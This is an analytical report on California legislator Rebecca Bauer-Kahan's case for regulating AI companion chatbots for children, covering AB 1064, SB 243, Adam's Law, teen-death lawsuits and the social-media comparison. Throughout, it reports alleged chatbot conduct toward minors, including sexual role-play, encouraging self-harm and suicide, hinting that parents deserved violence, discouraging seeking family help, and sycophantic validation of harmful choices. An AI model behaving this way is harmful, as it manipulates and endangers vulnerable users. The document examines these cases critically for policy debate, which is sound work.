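# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's arguments for protecting children from AI companion chatbots

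## Bauer-Kahan, companion chatbots and the bills

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly. Since early 2025 she has argued that AI companion chatbots are unsafe for children, and that companies should have to make them safe before anyone under 18 can use them. She wrote AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have required this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later she co-wrote a different bill on chatbots and children, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed.

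Voters in the 16th district, which covers East Bay suburbs including Orinda, Walnut Creek and Livermore, first elected Bauer-Kahan in 2018. Until then, according to her office's *Biography*, she was an environmental attorney who ran internal investigations to bring large corporations into compliance with environmental law. She had also handled intellectual property cases with big technology companies and taught law at Santa Clara and Golden Gate universities. She has three children and often speaks about AI as a parent.

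Much of Bauer-Kahan's influence on AI policy comes from chairing the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which hears the Assembly's AI bills before they go to the floor. GovBuddy's *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan*, a directory entry last verified on November 24, 2026, still lists her as chair. She has also written AI law, including a 2024 act that put a definition of artificial intelligence into California's statutes. The committee's staff write the analysis that members read before they vote on a bill, and her committee gave her bill AB 1064 its first hearing. In the committee's analysis, *AB 1064* (2025), staff quoted an industry coalition's objection that the evidence of harm to teenagers was thin, then rebutted it in their own voice, writing that companion chatbots "have been shown to present potentially deadly risks of harm." The analysis is therefore a useful source but not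 a neutral one, and only the passage labeled "author's statement" gives Bauer-Kahan's own position.

### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The user may treat it as a friend, a girlfriend or boyfriend, a mentor or a therapist. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, gives each user a single character that remembers past conversations and, according to the company's advertising, "develops its own personality and memories alongside you." Character.AI offers a large selection of characters, most of them made by users, including celebrities, historical figures and characters from films and books. Users can also create their own.

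When AB 1064 had its first hearing in April 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that Replika had more than 30 million users and Character.AI had more than 28 million a month. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that the average user of Character.AI's app spent 93 minutes a day talking to a chatbot in September 2024, 18 minutes longer than the average TikTok user spent on TikTok. Character.AI has since announced a ban on users under 18.

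It is less clear how many of these users were children. Committee staff took their figures from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, according to which roughly half of teens use chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. The 2025 analysis applies these figures to chatbots in general, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) cites the same page of the report and applies them to "companion chatbots." The broader 2025 reading is safer, but it does not show how many teenagers use chatbots for company rather than for homework.

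The line between the two uses is blurry because a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini can also be a companion. Companies market these systems for many tasks, but the systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT as able to "act like a friend." These chatbots are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. Committee staff attribute this to tuning models on human feedback, which can reward answers that please.

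California's SB 243, a 2025 law by State Senator Steve Padilla, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, internal productivity tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices. The first version of AB 1064 used expected use rather than capability as its test, covering systems that people would foreseeably use to meet social needs.

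Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, objected to the breadth of AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes him as saying, "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition." He had a point, but a bill confined to apps sold as companions would have missed ChatGPT, the product at issue in several of the deaths that built support for these bills.

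### AB 1064 in 2025

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, in February 2025. Its lead sponsor was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's digital well-being. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that helps shape it and lobbies for it, while the legislator who carries it is called the author. In her office's announcement, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children*, she granted that AI could do a lot for education but complained that technology companies had "prioritized rapid development over safety."

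This first version covered much more than chatbots. It would have created a nine-member state board, with the governor, the Senate and the Assembly each appointing three members. The board would have had until January 1, 2028 to write rules sorting AI products into four levels of risk. The rules would have covered any product that children were likely to use or that companies or public agencies used on children. Committee staff described the scheme as modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for the riskier uses it allows.

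The top level, "prohibited risk," covered products whose foreseeable harm to children probably outweighed their benefits. It included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy on a child, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behavior. It also included systems that give children social scores and systems that assess children's emotional state outside medical settings. Developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children away from all of these. "High-risk" products, such as software that grades or disciplines pupils, would have needed assessments before and after release. The bill would also have required a public registry, plain-language labels and outside audits. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and children who suffered actual harm could have sued.

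AB 1064 started out as a general bill on AI and children, with chatbots as one item on a long list. In her author's statement from April, Bauer-Kahan called companion AI one of the "most potentially harmful" uses of the technology, but she asked for "a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI products targeted to children."

The bill passed easily in committee, 10 to 3 on April 22, and on the Assembly floor, 59 to 12 on June 2, according to PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *California AB 1064*. The floor discussion that day took about a minute, going by the hearing list in Digital Democracy's *AB 1064*.

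By September the bill covered only companion chatbots. It now barred companies from offering them to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that public outcry over reports of suicides and sexual role-play had helped the bill pass with votes from both parties. The Senate passed it 31 to 6 on September 10, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments 60 to 8 the next day.

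Padilla's SB 243 reached the governor in the same weeks as AB 1064. It was the milder bill, and its main requirements were telling users that they are talking to a machine and having a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Several technology trade groups opposed both bills at first, but after winning concessions on SB 243 they came to favor it as the alternative to AB 1064. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote, and the pediatricians warned that it could become "an empty gesture." Padilla and Bauer-Kahan backed each other's bills, and both said they would welcome Newsom signing the pair.

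Industry groups reported spending about five times as much as the bill's supporters on lobbying the California legislature in the first half of 2025. Lima-Strong found that the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000, the Computer and Communications Industry Association $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, $40,000. Among the supporters, Common Sense Media reported a little over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The filings also cover other bills and stop before the last weeks of the session, when lobbying probably peaked. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on digital ads over three months, and over two dozen of those ads attacked AB 1064 by name.

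Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2025). The same day, he announced that he had signed other child-safety bills, including SB 243, in the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership* (2025). He also signed AB 56, Bauer-Kahan's bill for warning labels on social media, but her statement in the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025) was angry. She accused the governor of siding "with Big Tech" and said that the other legislation he had signed, with the industry's support, "does not do enough to protect our kids." She did not name SB 243, but the description fits it. In September she had been content for SB 243 to become law alongside her own bill, but she thought it inadequate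 as a substitute.

### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he promised to work on a new one in 2026. Early that year, Common Sense Media first joined with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to propose a ballot measure that would have put a full set of chatbot rules to California's voters. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to both the measure and how the two had pursued it, and argued that the legislature was the better place to set the rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that by April the partners had paused the campaign but kept their ballot committee open.

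The ballot measure's text remained in use after the campaign ended. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Padilla intended their parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, to build on the measure's framework, and they amended the bills to match it. Adam's Law therefore derives partly from a proposal that a leading chatbot company helped put forward. AB 2023 had no outside sponsor, whereas Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064.

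The two bills also divided the advocates. Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition supported AB 2023. Children Now and Encode supported it too but wanted it stronger. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which had backed AB 1064, complained that AB 2023 did not go far enough. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 2023 unless Wicks eased requirements the coalition considered too prescriptive.

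Of the two bills, SB 1119 went to the governor. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Wicks wrote it and named it for Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, their joint announcement from the Office of Senator Padilla. They credited AB 1064 as the source of the law's liability for harmful chatbot outputs.

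Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported the signing that day as one of 13 bills on children and the internet. *Adam's Law*, a law firm's briefing (Eichen and Leong, 2026), gives the same date. OpenAI, the best-known chatbot company, supported the law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." AB 1064 had made that access conditional. Bauer-Kahan got a chatbot law with almost no votes against it, though it differed from the one she had first asked for.

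Bauer-Kahan's public case has rested on three arguments. She says chatbots have already drawn children into self-harm and suicide, as bereaved families have told courts and legislators. She argues that California let social media reach children with few rules and should not make the same mistake with AI. She also argues that companies should have to make companion chatbots "safe by design" before offering them to children.

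## Deaths, lawsuits and parents' testimony

Bauer-Kahan's first argument links the design of companion chatbots to the deaths of particular children. She made it most fully in her author's statement for AB 1064, reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), an analysis for the bill's July hearing. Nearly the same statement appears in the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the analysis for the final vote in September, although the bill was much smaller by then.

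### From imitation to harm

Bauer-Kahan writes that companion chatbots simulate human personalities and present themselves as friends, romantic companions or mental health specialists. By analyzing a child's emotions and behavior, they can keep the child talking as a real person would. This blurs the line between what is real and what isn't, "especially for a still-developing brain." She warns of deep emotional attachment, stunted social and cognitive development, and manipulation of the child's behavior. Her evidence here is "stories" of sexual conversations and of chatbots encouraging disordered eating or suicide.

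Her statement lists attachment and manipulation together, but in the lawsuits the attachment comes first. They describe a child who comes to trust a chatbot, pulls away from family, and then receives dangerous messages from the chatbot when the child no longer confides in anyone else.

Senate staff quote a 2024 safety document in which OpenAI reported that some early testers of GPT-4o used language that suggested a bond with the model. OpenAI thought these instances looked harmless but wanted to study them over longer periods. It also said users might come to need less human company, which might help lonely people but damage healthy relationships.

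Bauer-Kahan says that chatbots read children's feelings in order to keep them engaged. That intent is harder to show than the ability to read feelings, since a chatbot can turn out flattering without anyone intending to hook children. The ability also has innocent uses. At AB 1064's first hearing, Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that a learning program could detect a child's frustration and adjust its teaching.

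The claim that chatbots blur the real and the unreal is the weakest part of Bauer-Kahan's argument, though her conclusion may not depend on it. In a 2026 paper quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Fraser and colleagues wrote that users are often fully aware, when they reflect, that a chatbot is not a real person, but still find the contact meaningful. Children may be more easily confused than the users in that research, as Bauer-Kahan supposes. But if attachment can form without confusion, reminding a child that the chatbot is a machine, as SB 243 requires, will do little to prevent it.

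Downey also complained that the bill never defined "ongoing emotional attachment" or explained when an attachment becomes harmful. The objection was reasonable, because children get attached to many harmless things. The September version of AB 1064 dropped attachment as a ground for keeping a chatbot from children. It instead listed harmful behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm, which a company can test for more easily than a child's state of mind.

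### Four cases

The analyses of AB 1064 include the cases of Sewell Setzer III, Adam Raine, and a Texas teenager known as J.F. The analyses of the 2026 bills add Juliana Peralta's case.

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. According to the lawsuit, he had become isolated over several months while holding highly sexualized conversations with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a Florida judge rejected the company's First Amendment defense and let the case proceed under product liability law, which holds companies responsible for defective products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that the case had settled, so it will not produce a verdict on whether the chatbot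 caused his death.

J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, survived, but within six months of starting to use Character.AI he had begun to injure himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrawn from his family. His mother found the conversations when she searched his phone. The family's suit, which the press reported in December 2024, alleges that chatbots encouraged self-harm, drew him into sexually explicit conversations and turned him against his parents. Most seriously, it alleges that one chatbot suggested that killing them would be a justified response to limits on his screen time. The message quoted in the final AB 1064 analysis is less direct but still alarming. In it, the chatbot wrote that it was not surprised that some abused children kill their parents, and that it had no hope for J.F.'s parents.

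Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her family alleges that Character.AI chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and engaged her in sexual conversations that would have led to a criminal investigation in other circumstances. CNN reported the lawsuit on September 16, 2025, five days after the legislature's last vote on AB 1064, so it played no part in the bill's passage.

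In their lawsuit over his death, Raine's family alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family, gave him extensive information on methods and encouraged him to drink alcohol. The case made the news in late August 2025, six months after AB 1064 was introduced, so it did not inspire the bill. Assembly staff cited it in September to illustrate the bill's reach, writing that the bill's definition covered the version of ChatGPT that had allegedly coached him.

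Bauer-Kahan and her co-authors have sometimes presented the family's allegations as established. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), a press release about the three legislators' bills, states that Raine ended his life "after being encouraged and coached to do so by ChatGPT" and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more often than he did. That count does not separate messages that encouraged suicide from messages that tried to prevent it. The content of the messages is better evidence. In the exchange that both Assembly analyses print, ChatGPT's replies acknowledge what Raine meant to do, but the conversation continues.

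In July 2026, committee staff still described the Raine, Peralta and J.F. claims as allegations. Complaints are one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote from months of conversation. The chat logs can still establish what the product sent to the child, but not what the child would have done without it.

### What the companies changed

During the 2025 debate over SB 243, Character.AI told Pluribus News that it took users' safety "very seriously" (*Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*). By then it was running a separate model for minors and had given parents more control over teenagers' accounts. On October 29, 2025, 16 days after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, news broke that the company would bar users under 18 from its chatbots. Committee staff also credit the company with adding age verification, screen-time notices and links to crisis help.

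OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2, 2025, a week after the Raine lawsuit made the news. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, control the rules for age-appropriate answers, and turn off memory and chat history. They would also be notified if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress. Meta, Google, Snap and xAI have also introduced protections for younger users.

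These changes support Bauer-Kahan's complaint that companies released chatbots to children first and worked on safety later, since the two companies facing these lawsuits added substantial protections after families had sued. The changes do not prove that the earlier products caused the deaths. Gail Pellerin, an Assemblymember who carried a separate 2026 bill on chatbots and suicidal users, told Bauer-Kahan's committee that users easily get around these protections.

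### The parents in Sacramento

No bereaved parent testified in person for AB 1064 at its first hearing, on April 22, 2025. Tracy Pizzo Frey, an adviser to Common Sense Media who had previously run responsible-AI work at Google Cloud, gave both pieces of supporting testimony in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She first read a letter from Garcia, who had found it too hard to attend, and then spoke for herself. Victoria Hinks, a bereaved mother, spoke that day for Bauer-Kahan's social media bill.

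Garcia wrote that her son had been happy and sweet all his life until the months before he died, when he became isolated, depressed and anxious. She discovered only after his death that he had been talking to chatbots. She wrote that they had engaged him in sexual role-play and provided "unlicensed mental health therapy," and that he got no help when he spoke of suicide. She called his long engagement with them "the catalyst" for his isolation, deterioration and death.

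Bauer-Kahan went further than Garcia, telling the committee that the absent witness had lost her son "because the chatbot coached him to take his own life." The messages that staff reproduced do not support the word "coached." In one of them, the character objected to his talk of suicide and told him not to hurt himself. In the last exchange, it urged him to come to it. Garcia reads this as encouragement, but it could also be a chatbot continuing a romantic role-play without understanding what he meant. Either reading is damning for a product used by a 14-year-old, but neither amounts to coaching. The word fits the allegations in the Raine case much better, which became public four months later.

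Garcia testified in Sacramento on July 8, 2025, for Padilla's SB 243, according to *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). Her best-known appearance in the Capitol was thus for a milder bill than AB 1064, which she supported in her letter.

In April 2026, Maria Raine, Adam's mother, joined Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Wicks at a press conference and testified for SB 1119 and AB 2023. She is a licensed clinical social worker, and CalMatters also lists her as a witness for a separate Padilla bill on the use of AI in psychotherapy. After the legislature passed SB 1119, which carries her son's name, she and her husband Matthew thanked all three authors in a statement from Padilla's office.

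Parents can describe how a child changed and what they later found on a phone, but they are less well placed to say what caused the change. Garcia sees her son's depression as a result of the chatbots, and the timing is consistent with that. The timing is also consistent with him becoming depressed for other reasons and turning for comfort to a chatbot that then made things worse or failed to help. In that case the company would still bear serious responsibility, but the chatbot would be one cause among several.

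### From the cases to a general risk

Bauer-Kahan has spoken as if it were settled that chatbots caused some children's suicides. At an April 2026 hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she said that California children like Adam Raine "have taken their lives as a result of these chatbots." She added that chatbots should be designed never to have such conversations.

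Bauer-Kahan treats the deaths as evidence of a wider danger, though skeptics can reply that a handful of tragedies among millions of users is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary child. In the April 2026 release from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, she said that Raine's death "is not an edge case; it is a warning." She argued that companies design these platforms to create dependency, so similar harm should be expected wherever children use them. Her sponsor, Common Sense Media, reasoned the same way in 2025. When the Senate passed AB 1064, the group counted "at least two" teenagers whose suicides were related to AI companionship. Its coalition called these the first known deaths of their kind and predicted more.

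The list has since grown. In July 2026 committee staff described eight incidents of self-harm, suicide or violence in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. Including Setzer's case, which staff discuss separately, six of the nine involve someone under 18. Not all of them fit Bauer-Kahan's account of attachment. A 16-year-old in Finland, for instance, used ChatGPT to help draft a manifesto and plan a stabbing attack, which looks more like the misuse of a tool than the manipulation of a lonely child.

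In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies about complaints from parents. The complaints described chatbots with adult personas pursuing romantic relationships with children, encouraging eating disorders, and telling a child to stop taking psychiatric medication and hide this from their parents. The attorneys general called such interactions "more widespread and far more graphic" than they had imagined, but they gave only a sample of complaints and no rate, which makes the claim hard to assess.

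Counting cases does not show how large the risk is. Millions of teenagers use chatbots, so some who die by suicide will have used one by coincidence. Only a comparison with similar teenagers who did not use chatbots could show whether the suicide rate is higher among users. Other cases have also probably gone unnoticed. J.F.'s mother learned of his conversations by searching his phone, and Garcia learned of her son's after he died, so other families may never have looked.

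Common Sense Media's research, as its coalition summarized it for the Assembly, found that 72% of teens had tried AI companions by May 2025 and that over half used them regularly. About a third used them for social or relational purposes, and often found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. Roughly a third of users reported a bad experience, such as discomfort with something the chatbot did, or had confided something serious to it instead of to a person. These are teenagers' own reports from one period, and "tried" can mean a single conversation. The survey also cannot establish whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier or whether teenagers who are already lonely seek them out.

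The crisis counselor Katrina Baker told Bauer-Kahan's committee in April 2026 that, in a nationally representative study, about one in eight adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was about one in five.

Common Sense Media has also tested the products, including in a risk assessment with a Stanford lab. Frey, who leads its AI risk assessments, told the committee in 2025 that companion chatbots had encouraged teens to drop out of school, run away from home, obtain drugs and weapons, and pursue sexual relationships with adults. The coalition later wrote that Meta AI, Character.AI and others "easily" produced harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. Common Sense Media was campaigning for the bill at the time, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the tests. The tests also don't measure how often children get such answers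 in ordinary use. But AB 1064's standard was what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing, and a test is more useful evidence of that than a survey or a lawsuit.

Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in an experiment that Assembly staff describe. A chatbot advised a fictional taxi driver who was trying to quit methamphetamine to take some to get through his week. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of a GPT-4o update four days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. It had praised one user who reported stopping medication.

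The best causal evidence in the committee's file concerns sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues, computer scientists at Stanford, reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI answers validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often on average than crowdsourced human answers did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI also made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. Users trusted sycophantic systems more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies a reason to keep them sycophantic.

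These findings support Bauer-Kahan's claim that a chatbot that pleases its user gains influence over the user's judgment, but not her further claim that this influence can lead to self-harm. The participants became more stubborn about quarrels, which is far less serious. By December 2025, one psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco had treated 15 patients who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, but the experts whom the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed would not say that chatbots cause psychosis.

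Some users clearly benefit from companion chatbots. Fraser and colleagues list emotional support, constant availability and freedom from judgment among their attractions, and write that the chatbots often complement human relationships rather than replace them. They may be especially useful to people who are going through a loss or have little access to human support. Minnesota's attorney general, a critic of the industry, accepted that several studies had found chatbots could benefit users in aggregate, but warned that the quality and safety of their answers were unreliable.

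A chatbot could comfort most of the teenagers who use it and still be dangerous to a few who are already in crisis, and an average across all users would hide that harm. Bauer-Kahan's case is much stronger for those few than for children in general. The narrower claim also gives companies a specific problem to fix, because the worst exchanges in these lawsuits took place after a child had told the chatbot about thoughts of suicide.

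## The comparison with social media

Better evidence on how dangerous companion chatbots are to an ordinary child could take years to gather. Bauer-Kahan's comparison with social media is an argument for regulating before that evidence arrives. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers let social media reach children before anyone had shown that it was safe.
2. Social media then harmed many of them.
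3. Once nearly every teenager used it, the harm was hard to undo.
4. Companies that profit from children's attention will not fix the problem unless someone makes them.

Conclusion: California should regulate companion chatbots early, while it still can.

Bauer-Kahan has stated much of this herself, but in the 2025 record her staff and allies drew the conclusion more explicitly than she did.

### Her words and her allies' words

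In April 2025, on the day of AB 1064's first hearing, Bauer-Kahan also presented AB 56, her bill for warning labels on social media. According to CalMatters' transcript, she told the committee that teenagers had "become a commodity" and that companies were harming them by trying to profit from their attention. She called social media "only a portion" of what was making teenagers suffer. Her colleague Josh Lowenthal went further, saying that social media use was directly tied to the mental health crisis, "no ifs, ands or buts."

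She also recalled that when she joined Facebook, it had a plain timeline and lacked the addictive features that came later. This complicates her argument, because if the early product was fairly harmless, it would have passed a safety check at launch and become harmful through later updates. Her account therefore supports repeated checks more than a single test before release.

Bauer-Kahan cited Buffy Wicks's earlier law on age-appropriate design to show how hard the harm is to undo. She said the law would be in force "but for the company suing." Dylan Hoffman of TechNet, a technology trade group, answered that his group had offered amendments to keep that law out of court and that a law that judges strike down helps nobody, but even by his account, years passed without the law's protection.

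In her author's statement for AB 1064, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, Bauer-Kahan wrote that companies had developed the technology "with profits in mind" rather than children's well-being. The statement cites no chatbot company's internal decisions to support this.

The staff draw the lesson for AI in their part of the same analysis, writing that past failures to regulate social media "arguably counsel in favor of a more proactive approach." Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode made the point more strongly in Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). He said leaders had promised for years not to repeat with AI the mistakes they made with social media, and AB 1064 was their chance to keep that promise.

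### AB 56 and the joint campaign

AB 56 treated social media as a product with a known health risk. The April 2025 version would show a label beside the user's feed for 10 seconds when the app opened, and a second warning after three hours of use. Bauer-Kahan said research finds that mental health starts to suffer at that point. An earlier draft blocked the feed until the user had seen the label, but she dropped this after Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin pointed out that people had used social media to find evacuation orders during the Palisades fire. Adults would see the labels too, because the attorney general's office, which sponsored the bill with Common Sense Media, wanted to reach the parents and relatives who decide whether a child gets the product.

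Hoffman predicted that users would learn to ignore the labels, which in any case did not tell teenagers which content or features were risky. *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that American adolescents averaged 4.8 hours a day on social media as of 2024. A typical teenager would therefore get the three-hour warning almost every day, which supports his prediction. Bauer-Kahan said she was open to adding practical advice for parents.

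A label is a modest remedy, and Irwin said at the hearing that she wished the legislature could do far more. AB 1064 was much stricter about chatbots. Bauer-Kahan's two bills fit the argument from precedent well, since a product is much easier to restrict before most teenagers depend on it for their social lives.

She campaigned for both at a press conference in San Francisco on September 26, 2025, while Newsom was still considering them. According to Common Sense Media (2025), she said that most Californians wanted their children protected and that she hoped the governor would "act as a dad." Denise Uhl, a therapist, argued for acting early, saying that children "won't miss what they don't know."

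Victoria Hinks spoke at the press conference about her daughter Alexandra, who died by suicide in August 2024 at 16. Her account concerned social media, not a chatbot. She had told Bauer-Kahan's committee in April that Alexandra's feeds showed her content about self-harm and eating disorders, that she scrolled for hours and grew isolated, and that she got around every parental control. Hinks said then that she had no doubt social media had played a major role. In September she added that it was "not the only factor" and that bullying at school had made things worse.

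Hinks's testimony directly supports AB 56, but it supports AB 1064 only if the two technologies endanger children in similar ways. Some bereaved parents are convinced they do. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes how families who lost children after social media use are campaigning alongside families who blame chatbots. "Same problems, just called a different technology," said one parent, who leads the group Parents Rise.

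### Did social media harm children?

The industry coalition that opposed AB 1064 rejected the premise of the comparison. It wrote to the committee that fears about chatbots and teenagers were a "moral panic" of the kind that often follows new technology. It cited a study that found no evidence that the association between adolescents' use of digital technology and their mental health problems had increased.

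That finding is weaker than the coalition needed, because an association can stay the same for years and still reflect real harm. If teenagers spend more time online, the total harm can even grow. The coalition also acknowledged that nobody had done such a study of chatbots, so the finding could not show that chatbots were safe. It cited other studies suggesting that chatbots could support adolescents' mental health, and these are a better reason for caution about a ban.

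Researchers have not settled how much harm social media does. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* says the evidence on screens is still debated, although nearly all the professional and government bodies that have reviewed it express concern. In a 2023 advisory that Bauer-Kahan's committee staff rely on, for example, the US surgeon general acknowledged that social media may benefit some young people but found "ample indicators" of a profound risk to others. Much of the research behind such warnings is correlational and, like the surveys of chatbot users, cannot show whether the use or the unhappiness came first.

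Courts have moved faster than researchers. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The companies blamed abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. The jury had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the platforms had created them. Hinks similarly describes social media as one serious cause among several in her daughter's death.

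The trial also produced evidence on profit. One internal Meta document read, "to win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that young users' safety had always been a priority. The documents make Bauer-Kahan's complaint about social media companies much more credible, but they concern Meta's social networks and don't show what chatbot developers were thinking.

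In June the judge denied a new trial, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform," according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

New Mexico brought a separate case, in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. In August, a judge there ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

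Meta agreed to settle the largest case, with 51 attorneys general, on August 26, about a week into a federal trial. It must pay $12.19 billion over 10 years, or $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The deal needed court approval, and Meta denied all wrongdoing, Scientific American (2026) reported. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continued, though some of these also ended early. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before trial, after the other defendants had settled, and in October Meta settled with another teenager in the middle of her trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

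A settlement doesn't prove causation, and the Los Angeles verdict concerns one woman. The litigation is stronger evidence that the harm was hard to undo. California joined the suit against Meta in 2023, and it took three years and a trial to get a proposed agreement on limits. Lawmakers could have set those limits when Instagram was new.

The comparison with tobacco, which Bauer-Kahan endorsed at the AB 56 hearing, is stronger than this evidence supports. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that cigarettes are always harmful and the research on them is beyond dispute, while chatbots differ from one another and no research that conclusive exists on them or on social media. ITIF is right, but a product need not be as deadly as tobacco to deserve safety rules. ITIF itself says that recent child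 suicides show a clear need for effective chatbot regulation.

### A conversation with a machine

Even if social media did harm children, chatbots may be too different for the same lesson to apply. Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist who studies cyberbullying, makes this case in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (Hinduja, 2026). He writes that online child safety has focused for 30 years on who is talking to a child, such as a predator or a bully. With a general-purpose chatbot, there is no other person in the conversation, and most teenagers use it for schoolwork and information. He worries that schools and legislators who regret their handling of social media will cut students off from a useful tool.

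OpenAI makes a similar distinction, though it accepts part of the lesson of social media. Its head of youth well-being, Lauren Jonas, said that "AI is not social media" in Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026), and argued that teenagers mainly use OpenAI's products for schoolwork. She also said the company wanted to avoid "the mistakes that were made before us."

Hinduja makes an exception for companion and role-play apps, which he thinks deserve their own rules because they simulate a relationship. That exception may be large, since in his own research 60% of teenagers who used conversational AI turned to it for friendship and 49% for emotional support. He also notes that Adam Raine reportedly first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over several months. His objection is a good argument against treating every chatbot like Instagram, but it does little to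 answer Bauer-Kahan's concern about companionship.

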